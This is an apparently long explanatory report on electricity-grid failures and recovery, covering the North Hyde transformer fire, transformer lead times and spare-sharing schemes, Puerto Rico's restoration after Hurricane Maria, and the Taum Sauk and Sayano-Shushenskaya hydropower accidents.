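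The loss of the transformers mattered more in the following months. National Grid, which owns the 275 kV substation, planned to return the neighbouring transformer to service in summer 2025 and replace the burnt one by early 2026. NESO warned that both dates could change. Until then, North Hyde had one working transformer, backed up by the lines from Iver. Two of Iver's transformers had been out since a fault in January and happened to be due back on 22 March. Without them, the area would have had less in reserve.

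### Seven years of postponed work

National Grid had known about the weak bushing since July 2018, when an oil sample showed moisture in its most serious category. The company's guidance was to treat such a reading as a sign of an imminent fault and replace the bushing. National Grid recorded the reading but did not act on it.

Staff postponed basic maintenance that might have given them another chance to sample the oil. They delayed it in October 2021 for more urgent work, in October 2022 because of a problem with the neighbouring transformer, and in September 2024 because a defect at Iver meant that North Hyde had to stay in service. They then moved the next date from May to November 2025, but the transformer burned before the work was done. In the meantime, they surveyed the transformer every three months with thermal cameras and radio equipment and found nothing wrong.

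National Grid rated the transformer's wear at 12.7 on a scale where 100 means the end of its life. The score excluded the bushings because they are replaceable. The fire-suppression system had been out of order since at least 2022, though NESO could not establish whether a working system would have helped. Ofgem (2025), the British energy regulator, opened an investigation into National Grid on the day NESO published its findings.

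Most of the postponements had a sensible reason, and two of them resulted from problems with other equipment. Long replacement times can therefore do harm even when no customer loses power, because nearby transformers are harder to take out of service while one is missing, and their maintenance gets delayed too. An AI agent scheduling this work could easily make the same choices, since each postponement looks harmless and staff could have reversed any of them until the bushing failed.

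### Why nobody keeps them on the shelf

Manufacturers design the windings and core of a large power transformer for each order. The buyer specifies the voltages on each side, the power rating, the reactance and often the dimensions, because the unit has to fit an existing foundation and match the lines and protective relays around it. A unit that connects 275 kV to 66 kV cannot be used at a substation that needs 345 kV and 138 kV, whatever its power rating.

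A transformer's core requires grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals mostly point the same way so that the magnetic field can pass easily. Few mills make it, and the United States has only one producer. Scrap cannot quickly relieve a shortage, because ordinary remelting destroys the crystal structure. Few factories can build the largest transformers, because the work requires heavy cranes, ovens that dry the insulation, high-voltage test halls and workers who can wind the coils by hand.

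A large power transformer weighs roughly 150 to 400 tons. In North America, the heaviest travel on special rail cars that carry the load slung between two sets of wheels, and there are only a few dozen of these cars. Moving a transformer can also require strengthening bridges or closing roads. National Grid shipped a 174-tonne transformer from Rotterdam to Somerset and up the River Parrett, then moved it through Bridgwater to a substation.

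### From months to years

In 2012 the U.S. Department of Energy estimated the lead time for a large power transformer at 5 to 12 months if it was made in the United States and 6 to 16 months if it was made abroad. Lead times later rose, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

| Period | Average lead time |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 50 weeks |
| 2024 | About 120 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks for power transformers, 144 for those that connect power stations |

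Lead times vary widely around these averages. In 2024 Wood Mackenzie gave a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units, and the longest waits that buyers report are four to five years. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) gives a lower figure of up to two years, four times as long as before 2022. Estimates vary with the transformer's size and whether the buyer already has a contract with the factory, but all of them rose steeply after 2021.

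The replacement planned for North Hyde would arrive within about a year, well below these averages. National Grid was already receiving new transformers for upgrades elsewhere, so it may have had a suitable one in stock or on order. Companies that buy transformers often can sometimes divert one from a project that can wait, which isn't possible for a small utility that buys one every ten years.

### How large the shortage could become

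Yao and Dvorkin estimated how much grid equipment the United States will need each year to 2030 and compared it with the materials likely to be available. They began with forecasts of new power stations and demand. In their model, every 1,000 MW of new generation needs 1,100 MVA of transformers at the power stations, 2,250 MVA on the transmission grid and 2,320 MVA on local networks.

They then added replacements for old equipment, using a standard formula for wear:

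share failed by age t = 1 − e^(−(t ÷ α)^β),

where α sets the typical lifetime and β sets how tightly the failures cluster around it. In the hopeful case for transformers, α is 49.6 years and β is 4.6, so 31% have failed by age 40. In the gloomier case, α is 41 years and β is 7.3, and 57% have failed by the same age. The North Hyde transformer was about 57 years old when it burned. Even in the hopeful case, 85% of transformers would have failed by then.

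Yao and Dvorkin then calculated the materials needed to make this equipment. For example, each 1,000 MVA of ordinary transformers needs 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper. They used international trade and production data to estimate how much of each material would reach American makers of grid equipment. When materials ran short, the model allocated them to transformers before inverters, chargers and data-centre equipment.

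In the table, the shortfalls for 2030 are in gigavolt-amperes (GVA, thousands of MVA), and the percentages are shares of that year's requirement.

| Case | Transformer shortfall | Shortfall in all grid equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth | Almost none | 120.3 GVA (16.0%) |
| High growth | 107.3 GVA (14.5%) | 269.6 GVA (28.5%) |
| High growth, shorter equipment lives | 92.7 GVA (12.6%) | 274.1 GVA (28.6%) |
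| High growth, trade disruption | 184.7 GVA (25.0%) | 342.6 GVA (36.2%) |
| High growth, 10% fewer transformers needed | 33.4 GVA (5.0%) | 193.9 GVA (22.3%) |

The last case assumes that operators let existing transformers carry more power whenever their temperature allows it. This cuts the requirement by 10%, which removes more than two-thirds of a 14.5% shortfall. Assuming shorter transformer lives slightly reduces the shortfall because the model then moves many replacements to before 2025.

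Transformers make up well under half of the headline shortfall of about 270 GVA, and many of those are small units on local streets. The high-growth shortfall runs from 202 to 347 GVA, depending on where material supply to the industry falls within its historical range. The model has no prices, so its transformer makers cannot outbid other buyers for copper, as real ones could. But it also leaves out factory capacity, and Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge that real deliveries may be slower for this reason. The study is better evidence that fast growth would strain supply than of the size of the shortfall.

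### Whether buying habits are part of the problem

The way utilities buy transformers may also contribute to long lead times. Each utility tends to insist on its own designs and order a few units at a time, so factories spend time on engineering and on switching between jobs. When lead times lengthen, buyers order earlier and may reserve more than they need, which makes the queue longer still. Manufacturers remember earlier slumps and hesitate to build factories for orders that could disappear.

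The remedy depends on whether materials or factory time limits production. If steel and copper are the limit, better purchasing mostly changes who gets served first. If factory time is the limit, common designs and firm orders several years ahead would let the same plants produce more transformers. Yao and Dvorkin provide some support for both explanations. Their calculation is about materials, but they also suggest that standard designs would make transformers easier to substitute and repair, and that variety in designs can be a weakness when supplies are tight.

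Utilities had insisted on custom designs for decades before lead times more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. Custom designs alone therefore cannot explain the increase, though they probably make the industry slower to respond to a surge in demand. Panic ordering could explain more of it, but it is hard to measure from outside because a precautionary order looks the same as one for a real project.

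### Three weeks or three years

The U.S. Department of Energy estimates that installing a spare transformer takes three to four weeks. Crews drain the oil and remove the bushings and radiators to reduce the weight, then move the unit onto a prepared foundation. They reassemble it, draw out moisture under vacuum, refill it with oil and test it before connecting it to the grid. The invented town received a nearby spare in ten days, less than half the shortest time in this estimate.

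Without a spare, recovery also includes specifying the new transformer, taking bids, designing it, waiting for a factory slot, and building and testing it. At the average lead time of 128 weeks, plus four weeks for installation, recovery would take 132 weeks, or about two and a half years. With a 210-week lead time, it would take just over four years. A suitable spare therefore saves at least two years in the average case.

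Even a nearby spare may not help. If its voltages or reactance don't match, engineers must study whether the substation can use it, and they may need to change relay settings or run it at reduced power. If a fire also destroyed the foundation and surrounding connections, preparing the site could take longer than moving the transformer.

### Who shares spares, and when

Utilities keep some spares of their own, mainly to cover ordinary failures. American companies have also set up four schemes for larger losses.

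| Scheme | Who owns the spares | What releases them |
|---|---|---|
| STEP (Spare Transformer Equipment Program) | The member utilities | A terrorist attack that destroys transformers, followed by a presidential declaration of emergency |
| SpareConnect | Whichever company has one | A request, which the owner may refuse |
| RESTORE | The member utilities | An agreed list of disasters, including natural ones |
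| Grid Assurance | The scheme's own company, which utilities set up | A qualifying disaster or attack on a subscriber |

STEP began in 2006, after the September 11 attacks made utilities worry about sabotage. Members must keep or buy a set number of transformers and must sell them to a member in need once the trigger conditions are met. RESTORE has similar commitments with a broader trigger. SpareConnect holds no stock but lets companies find out confidentially who might have a suitable unit. Grid Assurance buys transformers, stores them in secure warehouses and charges subscribers for the right to purchase them after a disaster.

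By July 2024 no utility had ever used STEP, and Grid Assurance had never supplied a transformer. One reason is that few events qualify. The most destructive attack on an American substation in STEP's first decade did not qualify for the program because the president had not declared an emergency. In that attack, in April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation in California and damaged 17 transformers. Operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout, and crews repaired the substation in about a month.

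The lack of use could mean that large losses are rare and that utilities can manage smaller ones with their own spares and private deals, but it does not show that the schemes work. South Australia's contracted black-start units had passed their tests earlier in 2016 and still failed when the state needed them. A sharing scheme could fail in even more ways, because it depends on rail cars, crews and a spare that fits. If several members lost transformers at once, they might also ask for the same unit.

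### A government reserve

Supporters of a national reserve argue that each utility buys spares for its own likely losses and has little reason to buy more for a rare disaster that hits the whole region. A government could hold spares for such disasters and spread the cost over everyone who benefits. Steady orders would also give manufacturers some reason to expand. The case is strongest for events that could disable transformers at many utilities at once, such as a severe solar storm, because neighbouring utilities would then have no spares to lend.

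Opponents of a government stock point first to the variety of transformers, which Kappenman also saw as an obstacle to sharing spares in the north-eastern United States. The stock would have to cover many designs or risk holding the wrong ones. It might also discourage utilities from buying their own spares. In a shortage, every transformer built for storage takes a factory slot that a new power station or an ageing substation could have used.

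In 2015, Congress asked for a plan for a national reserve of large transformers. The Department of Energy recommended in 2017 that the industry build up spares voluntarily, without a government-owned reserve. In June 2024, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials who advise the president, recommended a "virtual" reserve, in which the government would act as the buyer of last resort. With a guaranteed buyer, manufacturers could build transformers ahead of demand, and utilities would normally buy most of them.

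The virtual version avoids two of the objections, because the stock would turn over instead of ageing in storage, and the guarantee might add factory capacity instead of using it up. But the government would still have to choose which designs to guarantee and, after a disaster, decide who received them. It could sensibly start with the few voltage combinations that many utilities share, since one spare could then protect dozens of substations.

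The British response to North Hyde has focused on maintenance, fire protection and customers' own backup arrangements. None of NESO's 12 recommendations is for more spare transformers. In its response, *NESO's North Hyde report* (2025), the energy department (DESNZ) promised an Energy Resilience Strategy in 2026 and reviews of how companies manage their most important substations. That emphasis fits this case, because replacing one bushing in 2018 would probably have prevented the fire, and a spare transformer would not have shortened the blackout.

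### One lost transformer and twenty

Suppose a region has many identical substations. Each has three transformers, any two of which can carry the substation's peak demand of 100 MW. The region owns four spares that fit any of the substations, and crews need four weeks to install a transformer. The first new transformer arrives 128 weeks after the order, and another arrives every four weeks after that.

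If one transformer fails, the two neighbouring transformers carry its load and nobody loses power. Crews install a spare by week 4, and a new unit replaces that spare in the stock in week 128. The effect of twenty failures depends on where the transformers are.

| | One lost | Twenty lost, at twenty substations | Twenty lost, two at each of ten substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substations short of capacity at first | 0 | 0 | 10 |
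| Substations short after four weeks | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Last substation able to meet its peak | No shortage | No shortage | Week 152 |
| All substations back to three transformers | Week 4 | Week 192 | Week 192 |
| Stock of spares full again | Week 128 | Week 204 | Week 204 |

Customers notice nothing if the losses are spread out, but sixteen substations have no backup for more than two years, and another failure at any of them would cause shortages. When the losses come in pairs, ten substations are left with one transformer each and can meet only half of their peak demand. The four spares restore four of these substations, while the other six need new units from the factory. Those six are short a total of 300 MW at the peak until the first new unit enters service in week 132, and the last of them recovers almost three years after the disaster.

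Those customers would still have power much of the time, because demand is well below its peak for most of the day and one transformer would often be enough. Lines from neighbouring substations might cover some of the rest, as lines from Iver did for North Hyde. The likely result is rotating power cuts on the coldest and hottest days, limits on new connections, and transformers running hot for years, which wears them out faster.

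Six more spares would have ended the shortage in week 4. Utilities have told GAO that these transformers cost up to $10 million each, so six would cost up to $60 million, though prices have risen since. That looks like a good bargain if the paired loss happens, but an expensive precaution otherwise. The calculation assumes that every spare fits every substation. If the region used two incompatible designs and all ten damaged substations had the same one, half of the spares would not fit, and customers would have to wait for the factory to build more.

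## Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

On 20 September 2017 Hurricane Maria cut power to all 1.57 million electricity customers in Puerto Rico, and the last of them did not get it back until 15 August 2018. Most of the island's power stations could run again within weeks. Restoration took so long because the storm had broken tens of thousands of towers, poles and wires, though these are far simpler to replace than a large power transformer. When the grid failed again on 31 December 2024 and in April 2025, there was little damage, and nearly everyone had power back within two days.

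### What the storm destroyed

Almost two-thirds of Puerto Rico's generating capacity was in the south, while most people lived in the north, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Puerto Rico's electricity service is slow to return after Hurricane Maria* (2017). The power crossed a mountain range on lines owned by the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), a public utility about $9 billion in debt. Two weeks before Maria, Hurricane Irma passed just north of the island and cut off power to nearly 900,000 customers. PREPA had reconnected most of them when Maria arrived with winds of 155 miles an hour.

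*How Puerto Rico became the worst grid disaster* (Ferris, 2018) reports that Maria damaged 80% of the transmission towers, whereas a very strong mainland hurricane might damage 20%. The storm also flooded or heavily damaged two-thirds of the substations. Estimates of damage to the local network vary more. *Powerless* (Hosein, 2025), a Columbia Climate School case study, cites engineers who found damage to at least 10% of the half-million distribution poles, compared with 1 to 3% in earlier hurricanes, but it also repeats a claim that the storm knocked down 80% of all utility poles. The lower figure fits the repair work better, since the Army Corps of Engineers had delivered 51,000 poles by April 2018.

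All 12 power plants suffered some damage, but it was minor compared with the damage to the lines. Mayagüez restarted on 25 September, and Costa Sur, Cambalache and Aguirre had restarted by 5 October. Palo Seco, a 602 MW station near the capital, San Juan, stayed out of action, so the city depended on power from the south, which could not arrive until crews had repaired the long lines over the mountains.

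### How service came back

| Date | Time since Maria | Customers with power |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2017 | 1 month | 18%, some only partially |
| 20 December 2017 | 3 months | No count (load at 65% of normal peak) |
| 3 January 2018 | 3½ months | 58% |
| 10 February 2018 | Under 5 months | 75% |
| 20 March 2018 | 6 months | 93.4% |
| 18 May 2018 | 8 months | 98.9% |
| 15 August 2018 | Almost 11 months | 100% of those able to receive it safely |

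The October figure comes from EIA, the December one from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Situation Report* (2017), and the rest from GAO's *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019). There is no customer count for 20 December because PREPA could not produce one. Bloomberg's *U.S. Stops Trying to Count Puerto Rico Customers Without Power* (2017) reports that the department switched in November to reporting how much load had been restored, and warned that this did not translate directly into customers. A hospital or factory can draw as much power as hundreds of homes. When officials gave a customer count on 29 December, 55% had power, while generation was at nearly 70% of its level before the storm. If the gap was similar nine days earlier, about half of customers had power three months after the storm.

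The 100% figure for August leaves out buildings that were unsafe to reconnect, so a family whose house the storm had wrecked could drop out of the count without getting power. In December 2018 the island municipalities of Vieques and Culebra were still running on generators because they had lost the undersea line that used to supply them.

Román, Stokes and colleagues (2019), in *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, measured the recovery independently, using satellite images of lights at night. They divided the first six months into three stages and calculated, for each place,

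days without electricity = sum over the stages of (1 − light ÷ normal light) × days in the stage.

A town at 20% of its normal brightness for 60 days, 50% for the next 60 and 90% for the last 60 would lose the equivalent of 48 + 30 + 6 = 84 full days of electricity. Across the island, the loss reached 3.9 billion customer-hours by 20 March, an average of about 108 days for each of 1.5 million customers. The method mostly detects street lighting, which crews often repaired after homes and hospitals, so it probably overstates the later losses. It also counts light from private generators, which biases the estimate downward.

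### What set the pace

Almost everything had to come by sea. A barge could carry up to 100 trucks, but loading and securing them took two days and the voyage took one or two weeks. Before Irma, PREPA's chief executive had said that the island had enough equipment for 45 days, which turned out to be wrong. Utilities recovering from Irma, Hurricane Harvey and wildfires in California had already claimed much of the mainland's stock of poles and wire, and some of the equipment used in Puerto Rico was not standard on the mainland. Crews sometimes stood idle for lack of parts.

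PREPA also had too few crews at first. American utilities normally lend each other workers after a storm, but PREPA's chief executive did not ask for them because he believed PREPA could not reimburse the other utilities. Instead, he hired Whitefish Energy, a two-person company from Montana, on a $300 million contract that led to a political scandal and his resignation. PREPA asked for help only on 31 October, after the federal government had promised to pay. PREPA had no command structure for emergencies, so Carlos Torres, a retired New York utility manager, had to build one. The borrowed crews began to arrive in mid-January.

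According to GAO's weekly figures, Puerto Rico had 1,835 lineworkers on 3 November, about one for every 850 customers. The number peaked at nearly 6,000 in early February, one for every 260. On the mainland, almost 60,000 workers responded after Irma, which had cut power to about 6 million customers, so there was one worker for every 100 customers without power.

More lineworkers seem to have sped up the restoration of power, at least in the winter, although Torres argued that they would not have helped because the island's steep hills and narrow roads had no room for them. From 3 January to 2 February, with about 4,000 lineworkers on average, the share of customers with power rose by 0.44 percentage points a day. Over the next four weeks the average was about 5,600, or 41% more, and the share rose by 0.62 points a day, also 41% more. Supplies improved over the same period, which may explain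 part of the faster pace, but there is no sign that crowding slowed the work.

Difficult terrain especially delayed repairs for the last customers to regain power. Maria's rain set off about 40,000 landslides, and many towers stood on hilltops where PREPA had installed them by helicopter. Crews also followed the usual rule of restoring the most customers in the least time, which favours dense areas. Román and colleagues found an average of 131 days without electricity in rural municipalities and 115 in urban ones. Within the municipality of Ponce, the city was without power for 96 days and the rest for 148. In the larger cities, the rule also left poorer residents waiting longer, because many lived in detached houses with overhead lines, while newer and richer developments often had underground lines and a single connection to the grid.

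### Damage or disorganisation

Most of the officials GAO interviewed blamed the slow recovery on some combination of logistics, scarce materials, an insolvent utility and a lack of federal planning for rebuilding a grid. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave the Army Corps of Engineers the job ten days after the storm, although the Corps had never led a grid repair in a domestic disaster and had no contract ready for one. GAO does not estimate how much delay each factor caused, but Ferris attributes at least six weeks to PREPA's debt and its managers' handling of it.

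The U.S. Virgin Islands offer a rough comparison for Puerto Rico's recovery. The same two hurricanes damaged more than 90% of the above-ground power lines there, and the local utility was also insolvent, but federal line crews were on their way within a week of Irma. The territory restored power to 90% of customers 110 days after Irma, while Puerto Rico took 168 days after Maria. Puerto Rico's greater size and its mountains must account for part of this eight-week difference. Better organisation might therefore have saved a month or two, and perhaps more for the last few customers, but the repairs would still have taken months. *Power Down in Puerto Rico*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, gives early official estimates of four to six months for Puerto Rico.

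The two causes are hard to separate completely because bad management also increased the damage. PREPA had cancelled its tree-cutting programme to save money, and FEMA officials told GAO that this contributed to the destruction of the lines.

### How many people died

The government first reported 64 deaths. That count was far too low, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, because Puerto Rico had not adopted the federal procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. A government-commissioned study then put the toll at 2,975.

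That figure is an estimate of excess deaths. Researchers use records from earlier years to model how many people would have died without the storm, and subtract this from the number who did die. The method doesn't require deciding whether the storm caused each death, so it can include the death of a patient whose treatment stopped months later. The estimate depends on the model and on how many people were still on the island. If 2,400 people would normally die each month and 5% of residents leave, the expected number of deaths falls by 120 a month. Over six months, a model that accounts for the departures would estimate 720 more excess deaths from the same death records than one that ignores them.

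This is one reason the death toll estimates differ, with Román and colleagues citing a range from 700 to 8,400. A review of the studies concluded that 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths may have occurred by early spring 2018, allowing for people who had left the island. The commissioned estimate is close to that range, and the evidence for a toll in the thousands is much stronger than the evidence for any exact number.

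Those deaths are harder to attribute to the loss of power. A long outage can stop dialysis and breathing machines, spoil insulin and cut off calls for help, and a month after the storm 25 of the island's 69 hospitals had no grid power. But the island had also lost running water, roads and phone service, some because of the outage and others because of the storm itself. Comparing places with long and short outages would not fully isolate the effect of the outage, because remote and poorer communities tended to wait longer for power and also had worse access to care. The outage probably contributed to many of the deaths, but an excess-death total cannot show how many people would have lived if power alone had returned sooner.

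### The same grid without the destruction

At 5:30 a.m. on 31 December 2024, nearly 90% of Puerto Rico's 1.47 million customers lost power. A preliminary review by LUMA Energy, the private company that took over the lines in 2021, pointed to a fault in one underground cable in the south. The grid failed to isolate the fault, and generators across the island disconnected. By the next afternoon, 98% of customers had power again, according to PBS News' *Power restored to nearly all of Puerto Rico after major blackout* (2025). However, El Nuevo Día, a Puerto Rican newspaper, reports that service was unstable for more than 72 hours.

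The blackout of 16 April 2025 followed much the same course. El Nuevo Día's *What caused the blackout on Holy Wednesday?* (2025) reports LUMA's preliminary findings that a transmission line in the north failed where vegetation had grown too close, and that at least three layers of protection did not contain the fault. LUMA was responsible for trimming the trees, so its account needed independent checking, and the government opened its own inquiry. All 1.4 million customers lost power, and Associated Press' *Crews restore power to nearly all clients after island-wide blackout hit* (2025) reports that 98.8% had it back in less than 48 hours.

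Hurricane Fiona in 2022 falls between these blackouts and Maria. It was much weaker than Maria, but its wind and floods damaged the grid and blacked out the whole island.

| Event | Damage to the grid | Time until at least 95% had power |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 80% of transmission towers, two-thirds of substations | 190 days |
| Hurricane Fiona, 2022 | Wind and flood damage | 18 days |
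| 31 December 2024 | One cable | About a day and a half |
| 16 April 2025 | One line | Less than 2 days |

An island with steep mountains, old power stations and a weak grid can therefore restart in two days if its lines are standing. Rebuilding the lines takes much longer because of barge shipping, difficult terrain and scarce poles, which hardly affect a restart. In January 2020 an earthquake knocked out Costa Sur, which had been producing 40% of the island's electricity. Hosein reports that at least 250,000 customers were without power for a week. That outage was far shorter than Maria's because other plants and backup units could replace much of the lost output, whereas Maria was a common-cause failure that took out most of the main lines.

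An AI agent operating this grid could have caused blackouts like those of 2024 and 2025 by mistake, but it could not have brought down 80% of the towers with switching commands.

The comparison does not show how much of the 11 months it took to restore power after Maria was due to poor organisation, because the later blackouts barely tested the ability to rebuild. By then, LUMA had also replaced PREPA as operator of the lines, and federal money had paid for repairs. The later blackouts were also partly connected to the storm. According to GAO, some of the emergency repairs were temporary, such as lines attached to damaged poles. In April 2018 contractors accidentally felled a tree onto one transmission line and cut off 840,000 customers, because other major lines were still out of service and there was no backup. A week later another line failure blacked out the whole island. By 2026 Puerto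 Rico had received only about $2.7 billion of the $11.1 billion that FEMA had set aside for rebuilding the grid, according to NOTUS's *Puerto Rico Is Still Waiting on Billions in Aid*, and GAO reported that outages had become more frequent.

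## Dam and hydropower failures: Taum Sauk and Sayano-Shushenskaya

A hydropower plant's own controls can destructively release the energy stored in a full reservoir, without any storm or attack. In December 2005 the pumps at Taum Sauk, in Missouri, overfilled a mountaintop reservoir until its wall gave way. In August 2009 a turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya, in Siberia, burst upward out of its pit after a night of rapid load changes, and 75 people died. Each plant took more than four years to return to full service.

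### A reservoir with no spillway

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant. When demand is low, it pumps water from a lower reservoir to an upper one on Proffit Mountain, and when demand is high, the water runs back down through the turbines. The upper reservoir held 4,350 acre-feet (about 5.4 million cubic metres) of water some 800 feet above the lower one. This stored about 3,600 megawatt-hours, enough to run the 450 MW plant at full output for eight hours.

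A ring of dumped rock more than a mile long, topped by a 10-foot concrete wall, held the water in Taum Sauk's upper reservoir. No river fed the reservoir, and it had no spillway to release excess water safely, so only the pump controls kept it from overflowing.

### How the sensors came to read low

In autumn 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, covered the inside of the reservoir with a plastic liner to reduce leaks and replaced the level instruments. The new sensors sat near the bottom, in pipes running down the slope, and measured water pressure. The software then calculated

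water level = height of the sensor + depth of water above it,

and assumed that the sensor's height never changed. If a sensor rose by four feet, it would have four feet less water above it, so the calculated level would be four feet too low.

The installers did not want to pierce the new liner with anchor bolts, so they tied the pipes to two steel cables attached only at the top and bottom of the slope. The fastenings failed and the pipes bowed out sideways, which lifted the sensors (FERC, *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach*, 2006). The pumps probably caused this, since Hendron, Ehasz and Paul found in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006), an independent investigation for FERC, that the readings became erratic mainly when both pumps were running.

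AmerenUE had several warnings. On 25 September 2005, winds from the remains of Hurricane Rita blew waves over the wall, and the water cut gullies in the rock behind it. Two days later, staff climbed onto a vehicle to look over the wall and saw the water within four inches of the top. They dropped one sensor that disagreed with the other two and added 0.4 feet to the remaining readings. In early October they found the bowed pipes and lowered the automatic stopping level by two feet. They scheduled the repair for spring 2006 and meanwhile checked the real level by eye only once a week. FERC, which licensed the plant, learned of all this only after the breach.

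The two-foot correction allowed for the error that staff knew about, but the pipes could still move. On the morning of 13 December, a gauge in the tunnel to the turbines showed a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. That night both pumps ran for 20 minutes while the indicated level rose 1.15 feet instead of about three. The control system recorded both discrepancies, but it had no alarm for a level that rose too slowly.

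### The backup probes

A separate system was supposed to stop the pumps if the sensors failed. It used two probes near the top of the wall that completed an electrical circuit when water touched them. In November 2004 both probes were below the lowest point along the top of the wall, and either one could stop the pumps.

False alarms, which staff blamed on waves, kept stopping the pumps, so staff changed the software to stop them only after both probes had been wet for 60 seconds. Someone also raised the probes by nearly a foot and a half. Federal investigators found no record of when or why, but the Southeast Missourian reports that a state inquiry found a plant manager and a contractor had moved them a year before the collapse.

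At their new height, the probes were still below the top of the wall beside them. But the rock had settled unevenly since 1963, and 33 of the wall's panels were lower than the upper probe, so water would spill over those panels before it reached the probe.

| | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Backup probes as first installed | 1.0 and 0.8 feet below |
| Automatic stop for the last pump, from October 2005 | 3.0 feet below |
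| Sensor reading when the last pump stopped | 3.3 feet below |
| Backup probes on 14 December 2005 | 0.4 and 0.7 feet above |
| Estimated real water level | 0.7 feet above |

### The morning of 14 December

The first pump stopped automatically at 4:39 a.m. The other kept running because the sensors showed more than two feet of room. At 5:15 an operator at a remote control centre stopped it by hand, following instructions to do so just before the automatic limit. The operator relied on the same false readings as the software, so the manual check added no protection.

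By then water had been running over the lowest part of the wall for about 21 minutes according to FERC, or about eight minutes if the rise slowed when Hendron and colleagues think it did. The water probably wetted the lower probe but not the upper one for the full minute, so the backup system neither stopped the pump nor sounded an alarm. FERC calculated that if the lower probe alone could have stopped the pumps after ten seconds, the peak level would have been about 3.6 inches lower. Some water would still have spilled over the lowest panels.

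### How the wall failed

Water falling from the top of the wall hit the rock below at about 25 feet a second and washed it out from under the footing. AmerenUE's consultants calculated that a wall panel would probably tip over once the water had undercut it by three feet. Each panel was 60 feet wide, and losing one would send about 200 cubic metres of water a second down the slope. Hendron and colleagues believe that erosion and shallow landslides together toppled the first panels, though they doubt anyone will ever know the exact sequence.

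The breach grew to about 650 feet wide, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flow peaked at around 7,700 cubic metres a second, nine times the peak in the plant's emergency plan.

The wall broke where the overflow was only 0.2 to 0.3 feet deep, not at its lowest point, where the overflow was about 0.7 feet deep. This was probably because the rock at the break contained more sand and fine material and eroded more easily. Operators once overfilled Cabin Creek, a Colorado reservoir of about the same age that also had no spillway, but the dam survived. Its builders had used cleaner, compacted rock and a gentler slope.

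The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent while he, his wife and their three small children were inside. Rescuers found all five alive. The children went to hospital in critical condition with hypothermia and breathing problems, and later recovered. The water also caught two trucks and a car on a nearby road. Nobody died, largely because it was before dawn in December and the park's campground was almost empty. The lower reservoir was also nearly empty after the night's pumping, so it held most of the flood.

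### Four years to rebuild

FERC authorised the rebuilding in August 2007, 20 months after the breach. Contractors placed concrete from October 2007 to November 2009, and the plant returned to commercial operation on 15 April 2010, four years and four months after the breach. The investigation and approvals took almost as long as the concrete work. According to Witt's *Taum Sauk Pumped Storage Energy Center*, the new dam contains 3.2 million cubic yards of concrete, nearly as much as the Hoover Dam.

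The new Taum Sauk reservoir has an overflow structure that can release excess water without damaging the dam, according to Ameren (2010), the owner's parent company. Its level controls now include radar, pressure gauges, probes, a float switch and a video camera. These sensors work in different ways, so a single loose pipe could not cause them all to give false readings.

### Sayano-Shushenskaya: a night of load changes

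Sayano-Shushenskaya's ten turbines could together produce 6,400 MW. A large turbine of this type runs smoothly near full load, but at part load the water swirls as it leaves, causing pressure pulses that shake the machine. Unit 2 could run acceptably only below 265 MW or between 570 and 640 MW.

Unit 2 also had a history of vibration. After a repair in early 2009, staff rated its vibration satisfactory. *The Dam Buck Stops Nowhere*, an opinion column in The Moscow Times, says the vibration reached the permitted limit as soon as the unit restarted and had quadrupled by August, so the plant tried not to use the unit. The Investigative Committee of Russia, which investigated the deaths, reports that the turbine bearing was moving by 0.84 mm on 17 August, well over the limit.

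Sayano-Shushenskaya normally ran at a steady output while another station, Bratsk, adjusted its output to match demand. According to JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the official findings, Bratsk usually did 80% of the region's balancing and Sayano-Shushenskaya 20%. On the evening of 16 August, a fire cut Bratsk's control links, and the grid operator assigned all the balancing to Sayano-Shushenskaya. This was difficult because four aluminium smelters used 70% of the power on that grid, and their demand changed quickly.

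Earlier that year the plant had begun using an automatic system to share load among its turbines. Water Power Magazine reports that Unit 2 was the lead machine that night and took the largest swings in load. The plant's output ranged from 2,800 to 4,415 MW. Unit 2's load changed 12 times between midnight and 2:30, and it passed through its rough range about six times in the hours before the accident. At 8:13 it was producing 475 MW, in the middle of that range, and 25 seconds later its output had fallen to zero.

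### The cover and the flood

At Sayano-Shushenskaya, 80 bolts, each eight centimetres thick, held down the cover that kept water out of the turbine hall. Rostekhnadzor, Russia's industrial safety regulator, concluded that vibration had gradually cracked the bolts. JEPIC reports that six of 49 bolts showed no sign of breaking, which suggests that their nuts were missing before the accident.

When the cover gave way, water threw about 1,500 tons of machinery upward. The head of Rostekhnadzor said it flew 14 metres (Claims Journal, 2009), but a witness cited by IAHR (2020), an association of water engineers, estimated about three. Water from the reservoir then flooded the hall, destroying Units 2, 7 and 9 and severely damaging all the others except Unit 6, which was out of service for repairs. The Investigative Committee says that the staff were unprepared for a flood and could do nothing to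 save themselves. Rebuilding the plant took until 2014.

### Maintenance or control

Rostekhnadzor put most of the blame on people. Power Magazine's *Russian Report Finds Hydroelectric Plant Catastrophe Resulted from Negligence, Laxity* reports that Rostekhnadzor's investigators found faults in the plant's design, operation and repair, and accused six senior officials of negligence. The criminal case focused on the plant's managers and monitoring staff, who had kept Unit 2 running despite its vibration or had rated its condition too favourably. JEPIC's summary gives control a larger role, attributing the pressure swings that broke the bolts to a balancing task that exceeded what the plant could handle.

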